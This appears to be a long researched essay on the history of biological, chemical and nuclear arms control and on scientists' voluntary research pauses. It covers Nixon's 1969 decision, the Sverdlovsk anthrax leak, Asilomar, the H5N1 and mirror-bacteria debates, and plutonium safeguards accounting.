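In March 1968, nerve gas drifted from an Army test site in Utah and 6,000 sheep died. According to Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, the campaign gained its real momentum from this accident. Richard Nixon won the presidency that November and chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser. When Kissinger and Meselson ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson sent him papers and a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly microbe from space. Kissinger later told him that the novel had made a big impression on Nixon.

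Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for the formal review, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. He told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it lumped the chemical warfare programme together with biological research. Treating the two separately made it easier to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

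Nixon did almost exactly that on 25 November 1969. He renounced biological weapons, even for retaliation, ordered the stocks destroyed and limited research to defence. He kept the chemical stockpile but promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first. He agreed to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate and supported a British draft treaty banning biological weapons. He went further on biological weapons than the petition, which had not asked him to destroy any stocks, but he continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

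The military lost little when Nixon renounced biological weapons. He said that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* notes that they also acted slowly, depended on the weather and did not keep for long in storage. The review found no compelling military advantage in having them, and the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation instead. The historian Susan Wright suggests that the decision was partly a compromise with critics that gave up the weapons with the least military use and kept the chemicals that the Army wanted in Vietnam.

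*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers a different explanation. Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and planners feared that poorer countries would adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, Nixon was trying to persuade other governments that the weapons were useless when his own experts knew they could work. This reasoning was very close to Meselson's argument, though officials could have reached it independently.

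Meselson's influence is easier to see in the decision on toxins, poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make too. The November statement had left it unclear whether toxins counted as biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, while Kissinger's paper proposed banning only those made by living organisms. Meselson opposed both positions in a memo, quoting a newspaper editorial's question about how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". In February 1970 Nixon gave up all toxins, and Kissinger told Meselson that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to him. This is Meselson's recollection from more than 50 years later, but a copy of the memo survives with notes by Kissinger's assistant.

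### What the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire any microbe or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Members also had to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use within nine months. The forbidden activities do not include research.

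Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether work with microbes is legal depends on its purpose, a test lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to try out a vaccine, but it may not grow a tonne, because no vaccine trial needs that much. The convention has no list of banned microbes, so it also covers any that are engineered in the future.

The criterion's weakness is that somebody has to judge what the work is for. The 1946 plan avoided this problem by forbidding national plutonium reactors outright. The word "protective" causes the most trouble, because a defence laboratory may want to make a small amount of a weapon to learn how to stop it. White House officials saw the difficulty before there was a treaty. The minutes of an October 1969 meeting, *U.S. Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, record a request for a clearer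 distinction between offensive and defensive research.

The convention has no inspectorate, partly because the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors. Western governments did not hold out for inspection because they doubted that it would work in biology and had little interest in the weapons themselves. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. In 2022, Russia complained that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

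### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. No vaccine programme could have used so much, so the plant failed the general-purpose criterion. But an American team did not get inside until 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

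Throughout the 1980s, American officials had accused the Soviet Union of cheating, and if anything they underestimated the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, described the programme's extent after he moved to the United States in 1992. In February that year, President Boris Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true. Wade gave Nixon and Meselson much of the credit for averting an arms race in biological weapons, but the Soviet Union had kept developing them after the United States stopped.

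### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city closed to foreigners. When the American embassy asked about the outbreak the next year, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The CIA suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, and asked Meselson to look at the evidence.

Meselson thought the meat story might be true. Textbooks gave the incubation period of inhaled anthrax as about a week, but people had fallen ill over six weeks, much too long for a single cloud of spores. CIA analysts worked from a similar assumption but concluded that a cloud had killed the first victims and meat from contaminated cattle the later ones. Meselson recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he had also noticed that four villages where animals had died lay in a straight line. He thought the line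 might just follow a highway. In April 1980 he wrote that the only way to find out was to go there.

The Soviet government would not let him. In 1986 it invited him to Moscow to meet doctors who had treated the outbreak, and in 1988 he arranged for Soviet medical officials to present their evidence in the United States, including autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. In his article that September he called their account plausible. He said the American version needed "careful and objective review", and that more Soviet documents could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

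Meselson later said that he had only reported what the Russians told him and should have made clear that he did not necessarily believe it, but his article had presented their account more firmly than that. He had reason to favour the Soviet account, because a proven violation would have damaged the treaty he had worked for. He had also recently helped to show that "yellow rain", which the Reagan administration called a Soviet-supplied toxin weapon, was bee droppings. That finding gave him good reason to distrust American claims, but it was not evidence about what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

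Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team used a government list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes, and family interviews led by his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Animals had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

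Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base in the strip. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and very rarely during the rest of the month. Autopsy evidence from Russian pathologists showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks, so one cloud could explain both the early and the late deaths. Meselson and the CIA had both been wrong about the incubation period, though the CIA had been right about the leak.

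Meselson published a result that contradicted his own testimony, and the dispute might have lasted much longer if he had not kept asking to visit. But he made a serious mistake in 1988. Almost all his evidence came from officials of the government under suspicion, and he counted its consistency in its favour. In 1992 and 1993 he could check the official list against graves, relatives' accounts and weather records. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the Soviet doctors he had met in Moscow, became a co-author of the study that disproved their account.

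The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range was wide because they used two methods to estimate how many spores it takes to infect people, and the results differed by a factor of 150. American weapons experts thought pounds of anthrax must have escaped, and one said that he and his colleagues "hooted" at Meselson's figure. A release of less than a gram could have come from defensive research, which the convention allows, or from a small leak at a weapons factory, so the amount could not show what Compound 19 was for. Alibek said it produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and people from the programme later blamed the leak on a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace.

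### How the Chemical Weapons Convention differs

Chemists have a dual-use problem too. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses a general-purpose criterion, but it adds three lists of chemicals and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Members must declare their weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors then routinely visit plants to check the declarations. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, though none has done so.

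The chemical industry helped design this system. Meselson recalled that the industry's reputation had suffered after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides, and that companies liked the idea of opposing chemical weapons. Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help decide what inspectors could see and sample without learning trade secrets.

Under the treaty, states destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents while inspectors checked the work. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Inspectors had more trouble with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. A chemical arsenal is still easier to find than a biological one, because it consists of tonnes of material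 in tanks and shells, while a biological programme can destroy its stock in a steriliser and grow it again from a vial.

### The failed protocol of 2001

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required states to declare their main biodefence laboratories and certain production plants, accept short visits, and submit to investigations when another member suspected a violation. That July the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, saying it would not detect cheating and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed because they required consensus.

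Meselson blames the American drug industry's trade association, which he says did not ask the companies before opposing visits. Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told Meselson he would have welcomed inspectors, because the valuable secrets were in the research laboratories, not the factories. But they spoke after the United States had withdrawn, and Vagelos had left Merck in 1994, so the conversation is weak evidence of what the industry thought in 2001.

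The administration was right that a short visit could miss a great deal, since the same tank can produce a vaccine one week and a weapon the next. But inspection can still expose a large programme. In 1995 UN inspectors in Iraq, who had much wider powers than the protocol offered, found that the country had imported tons more microbial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. This finding helped force the government to admit it had made biological weapons.

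The United States also had defence work that it wanted to keep secret. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it. Three years earlier a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, had defended similar work at Compound 19, where he said staff had copied American bombs to learn how to assess an attack. Both governments called their copies defensive, and neither wanted foreign inspectors to judge that claim.

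### The talks in 2026

Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. The group was still meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He warned that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that any new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

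The American position has changed since 2001, at least in public. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention and develop an AI system to verify compliance. He did not explain how the system would work or whether it would involve visits to laboratories. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block an inspectorate.

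## The case for restraint by scientists themselves

Some scientists did not want to wait for a treaty. They argued that researchers usually see a danger first, because they know which experiments will soon be possible, and that researchers can stop work within weeks, while diplomats may need decades to agree. A voluntary pause cannot stop a determined government, but it can give everyone else time to find out how serious the danger is and to write rules.

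Voluntary restraint works only under certain conditions. Only a few groups can be capable of the work, because a single laboratory that carries on may undo the restraint of all the others. The groups must share enough norms to trust one another and agree clearly on what to stop and what to continue. They must also lose fairly little by waiting. A scientist may accept losing a few months, but is less likely to give up a career or a company. In *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, Peterson (2010) reports a similar view among commentators, who think such a pause might still work in a field that is new, small and free of commercial interests.

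Nuclear physics in early 1939 came close to meeting these conditions, and the attempt at restraint still failed.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In a 1935 letter to Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who later advised Churchill, he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

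Weart (1976) based *Scientists with a secret* on the physicists' papers and on interviews. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering then. His patent on the idea also made them suspect that he wanted money, although he had taken it out to gain some control over how people used the idea.

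News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Nobody yet knew whether each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep the work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi in wanting to play down an unlikely possibility and Szilard in wanting to assume the worst and take precautions.

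On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research in Paris. He suggested that physicists might need to withhold their results, and promised to cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later about another matter, and mentioned his own uranium experiments but said nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. The French team found that fission did release neutrons, assumed that Szilard had dropped his idea, and published in *Nature* in March.

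The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi still believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait.

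Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, then telegraphed a full scheme to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* did the same. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along and drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen.

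The French refused. In early April they cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that the report concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish at once.

His team had other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and the team hoped to develop nuclear power and needed the credit for its discoveries to raise money. They doubted that every laboratory would obey an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected the private manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union. Like Bohr and Fermi, they thought a bomb was many years away at best, because physicists still imagined one made from tons of natural uranium.

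The worry about leaks was reasonable, but the French might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their authorities. Both countries soon began official uranium research.

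### The silence of 1940 and Flerov's letter

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing research on fission, but American journals kept publishing it. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to intervene. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing before they had established their reputations. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

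Physicists were already withholding results, one paper at a time. Szilard had held back his own calculations for a reactor. Fermi had helped to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would show whether a reactor could use it. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but this time George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. German scientists later got the figure wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the correct figure might have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but publication would have removed only one of the German programme's obstacles.

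In June two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium, without noticing its connection to a bomb. Protests from other physicists helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications. On his own initiative, Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to his committee, which would release harmless ones and circulate the rest privately. He expected to publish the secret papers eventually, with their original dates and proper credit. The editors agreed, and within weeks he had the publication of American fission research under control.

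Breit had an easier task than Szilard. He needed the cooperation of a few editors in one country, at a time when France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence told him he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

The censorship had a drawback, because foreign physicists could see that the articles had stopped. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, according to the Nuclear Museum. By 1942 he was a Red Army lieutenant. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he got hold of recent foreign journals, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

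The army released Flerov from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western work. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, recalled that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb project, according to JF Ptak Science Books. But Soviet leaders also had spies' reports, so Flerov's letter was probably only part of what persuaded them.

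### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and to copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to work with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, but colleagues feared that the DNA might get into bacteria like those in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain it was safe. Many others entering the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs.

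Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or other hosts. The paper also urged caution with other animal DNA and requested an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

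According to Peterson, the closest precedent was the physicists' secrecy of 1940, but the biologists could pause openly because they had no secret programme to give away. Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise the conference that followed, later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium (Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*). They were hardly neutral, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also reports this. There was some outside pressure too, as the British Medical Research Council effectively banned the same experiments and one commercial supplier of enzymes told customers in a notice not to use them for the deferred work.

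### Asilomar

In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They were 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg's organising committee had chosen the scientists largely on colleagues' recommendations. The journalists had to stay until the end before filing their stories.

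The participants could not measure the risk without doing some of the experiments. *Trust in Science*, a later study of gene editing, quotes one of them, Philippe Kourilsky, asking how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk." Some scientists feared that if they called any experiment dangerous, the pause would become a permanent ban. Others thought governments would impose a ban if scientists looked careless.

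Berg recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. The British biologist Sydney Brenner added the idea of using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The scheme in the table comes from *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

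| Estimated risk | Kind of work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Ordinary hygiene for a medical laboratory |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to cause disease or upset the environment | Restricted access and safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Work with a significant chance of producing something harmful | Filters, lower air pressure and weakened bacteria |
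| High | Work that could seriously endanger staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated waste and weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |
| Too high for now | Work with DNA from very dangerous germs or with toxin genes, and large-scale production of potentially harmful substances | Postponement |

The participants agreed that most research should resume under these conditions, and that they would raise or lower the levels as they learned more. An NIH committee then turned the scheme into official guidelines. Its draft in the summer of 1975 was looser than many scientists wanted, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The version the NIH issued in June 1976 was stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

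The NIH had no legal power to regulate research, so it made compliance a condition of its grants. Other federal agencies did the same, and most companies complied voluntarily. British regulators could enforce their rules against companies as well. Most other western European governments eventually adopted the British standards, after stories of researchers moving experiments to countries that allowed them.

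### How the rules loosened

Scientists reviewed the evidence at workshops in 1977 and 1978 and concluded that the most frightening possibilities, such as accidental "super" germs, were very unlikely. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the NIH eased its guidelines in stages. In December 1978 the NIH reissued them with a formal procedure for making changes. In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for many experiments with a laboratory strain of bacteria used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain.

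In 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the call for a pause, and a colleague proposed making the remaining guidelines voluntary. The NIH committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a simpler version that institutions with NIH funding still had to follow. In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most of this work was no longer regulated.

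The NIH could loosen its guidelines faster than Congress could probably have repealed a law, which supports Berg and Singer's case for flexible rules. But biologists' willingness to give up profitable research permanently was never tested, because the evidence favoured continuing it.

### Who made the rules

Critics complained that the scientists had mostly consulted one another. The organisers did invite Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People. When he could not come, they turned down the junior colleague he suggested, because they wanted senior scientists. The meeting concentrated on how to do the research safely and hardly discussed whether to do it at all. The NIH then regulated research it also funded, and scientists lobbied Congress to leave it in charge. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

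Defenders replied that only people who knew the science could estimate such unfamiliar risks. The process also became more open after Asilomar. The NIH invited public comments on its guidelines and in December 1978 added 14 members to its committee, six of them non-biologists. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held its own hearings before a review board of mostly local residents. In 1977 the city let the research continue but required extra containment and health monitoring. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how this turned a question of research policy into one of urban public health. The Cambridge case also weakens the claim that only specialists could make sensible rules.

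Some scientists thought the precautions cost too much. At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that spending on safety would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer, so "it behooves us to accept some risk" (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). But laboratory staff and neighbours would have shared that risk, and most of them had no say. Scientists waited about two years after the call for a pause for the NIH guidelines.

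Critics also objected that Asilomar left out weapons. Baltimore told the participants at the start that biological warfare was not on the agenda. Berg and Singer later defended a similar decision to leave out the ethics of genetic engineering, saying that there was too little time and that its applications were still speculative. In June 1982 the NIH committee refused to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons because it thought, correctly, that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered this. The Soviet Union was violating the convention, but an American funding agency's guidelines would not have stopped it.

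### The influenza pause of 2012

Flu researchers stopped after they had done the experiments that caused alarm. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison separately reported that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in the virus health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the altered viruses might escape or that someone might copy the work.

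That December an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended it while governments discussed safety rules. The advisory board changed its position in March after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his final version to the journal. The journals published both studies in full that spring and summer.

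The researchers ended their pause in January 2013 for countries that had decided how to regulate the work. American-funded laboratories had to wait for new federal rules, which arrived the next month. The pause had given governments about a year to write rules, though some still had not. It did not settle whether the experiments were worth the risk. In October 2014 the US government halted new funding for similar work on influenza and two other viruses, and it lifted the restriction in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for research that officials considered dangerous, pending a new policy. Imperiale and Casadevall, in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), see the influence of Asilomar in these arguments about making germs more dangerous.

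### The warning about mirror bacteria

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria long before anyone could build one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural DNA is right-handed, and natural proteins are made from left-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which might be useful as medicines. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules, and immune systems, predators and most antibiotics might fail to stop it.

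In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that the bacteria would cause "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed it was safe. They wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue, and suggested that governments consider rules for technologies that could lead to a living mirror cell.

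Some of the group had been working towards mirror life themselves but decided to stop. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million for research aimed at mirror cells. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

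Scientists would lose little by giving up the goal of creating mirror organisms. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, argues that these organisms have no practical benefit to weigh against their risks. Deciding which research to give up is harder, because work on useful mirror molecules may also bring a mirror cell closer. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that nearly all the experts oppose creating mirror organisms but are finding it difficult to prevent.

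A small group of willing scientists may not be enough over the next 30 years. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who helped write the report, told the American Association of Immunologists that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed" (AAI, 2025). Scientists have since discussed the danger at meetings in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere. A fund set up to support these discussions asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, whose proceedings appeared as *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026).

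Governments were further behind in 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention does not forbid peaceful research that might create a mirror bacterium, and no treaty dealt specifically with mirror life. In July the research organisation RAND proposed that the United States try to prevent the creation of mirror life "by anyone, anywhere" (*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, 2026). In the full report, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urged American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties because both would take a long time.

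## Could the 1946 plan have been agreed and inspected?

The American plan of 1946 failed, and people still disagree about whether it had to. To succeed, it needed Stalin's consent and staff who could tell if anyone was stealing plutonium. The evidence on whether staff could detect theft is mostly about measurement, and much of it comes from plants that opened decades later. There is less evidence on whether Stalin would have consented.

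### What the UN's scientists found

In the autumn of 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission's scientists cautiously reported that they knew of no fact that made control technically impossible. They took no position on whether governments would accept control and did not recommend a system, according to the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

The scientists thought that safeguarding mines would not be too difficult. They worried more about plants that produced concentrated nuclear fuel, because a state could use the product directly in a bomb. The full commission then reviewed the industry stage by stage and decided that inspectors could police mines and refineries if they had unrestricted access and did their own weighing and chemical tests. At refineries, they would also need the right to shut the plant down and count what was inside. Licences and periodic visits would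 be enough for small research reactors.

The commission wanted an international agency to appoint the managers of enrichment plants, plutonium extraction plants and some reactors. One reason was that the accounts at these plants, which compared the material going in with the material coming out, were not yet reliable. The commission also said the work was dangerous enough to need international managers even if the accounts greatly improved. But it did not insist on ownership. It said the agency need not own mines or unmined ore, and it left open who would own the fuel.

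In December the commission went further than its scientists and declared control feasible "scientifically, technologically, and practically". The Soviet delegate did not take part in discussing the draft.

### Eighty kilograms in doubt

Japan's Rokkasho plant is a modern example of why the accounts mattered so much. It would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and is designed to produce eight tonnes a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). Its operators would measure the plutonium entering the plant, leaving it and remaining in the tanks and pipes, but the figures would never match exactly. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) puts the usual discrepancy at such plants at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material passing through.

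One per cent of 8,000 kilograms is 80 kilograms, so at the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms a bomb, the accounts would leave ten bombs' worth in doubt each year. SRS Watch (2023), a nuclear watchdog group, reports that Japanese power companies expect a lower output of 6.6 tonnes, which would still leave about eight bombs' worth in doubt. Cochran thinks the IAEA's figure is much too high. He estimates that a bomb slightly more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima needs 3 to 6 kilograms, depending on the builders' skill, so 80 kilograms would make 13 to 26 of them.

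An uncertainty of 80 kilograms does not mean that anyone has taken 80 kilograms, and inspectors might still notice if someone did. Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, and inspectors set their alarm to go off by mistake one year in twenty. They would have about a 26 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 80 kilograms, but only about a 6 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, which is barely above the 5 per cent rate of false alarms.

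Closing the accounts every month would help inspectors catch a sudden theft, because less plutonium passes through in a month than in a year. It would help less against a slow theft. According to *Data*, from CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, discrepancies that stay below one bomb's worth each year can add up to more than that over several years.

The amount of material in doubt also depends on the size of the plant. If a plant separated only 100 kilograms a year, an error of 1 per cent would leave one kilogram in doubt, too little for a bomb. The plants of 1946 were far smaller than Rokkasho, and the commission complained that their measurements were poor. As plants grew, even good measurements could no longer rule out the loss of enough material for a bomb. PNNL, an American government laboratory, describes this problem at a plant built in the 1970s at Barnwell, South Carolina,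 that could process five tonnes of used fuel a day.

### What ownership and inspection would each add

If an international authority ran Rokkasho, its staff would use the same instruments and would still have 80 kilograms in doubt. But a government would find it harder to exploit that doubt. A national operator can hide a theft within the measurement error, whereas the host government of an internationally run plant would have to recruit people inside it or seize it openly. The example therefore supports the consultants' preference for international ownership.

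Inspectors have other tools that do not require weighing plutonium. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors need not measure its contents again. A camera can record someone moving a cask at the wrong time or through the wrong door. A surprise visit gives the operator less time to put things back. These tools would leave the 80-kilogram error unchanged but give inspectors more ways to catch a thief. If the accounts gave a 26 per cent chance of detection and the seals and cameras independently gave 50 per cent, the combined chance would be 63 per cent. An operator can try to defeat these checks by tampering with the seals, falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

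Surprise visits have worked best at enrichment plants. In the early 1980s six countries agreed on a system that let inspectors into the centrifuge halls on short notice. In 1995 inspectors began swabbing surfaces there for uranium particles, which made it much harder to produce bomb-grade uranium secretly in a declared plant. But Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist whom Cochran quotes, noted that inspectors still could not tell whether the operator made extra low-enriched uranium after they left.

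Hidden enrichment plants are harder to find now than in 1946. The commission expected such plants to have distinctive features that would reveal them, which was reasonable when the only examples were as big as Oak Ridge. Miller estimated that a modern centrifuge plant could make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year in about 500 square metres, roughly the area of two tennis courts.

Even inspectors who detect a theft may do so too late. Cochran calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, and in 2005 the IAEA aimed to detect the sudden loss of such material within a month. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that states should forbid plants like Rokkasho unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance that they would detect any significant theft.

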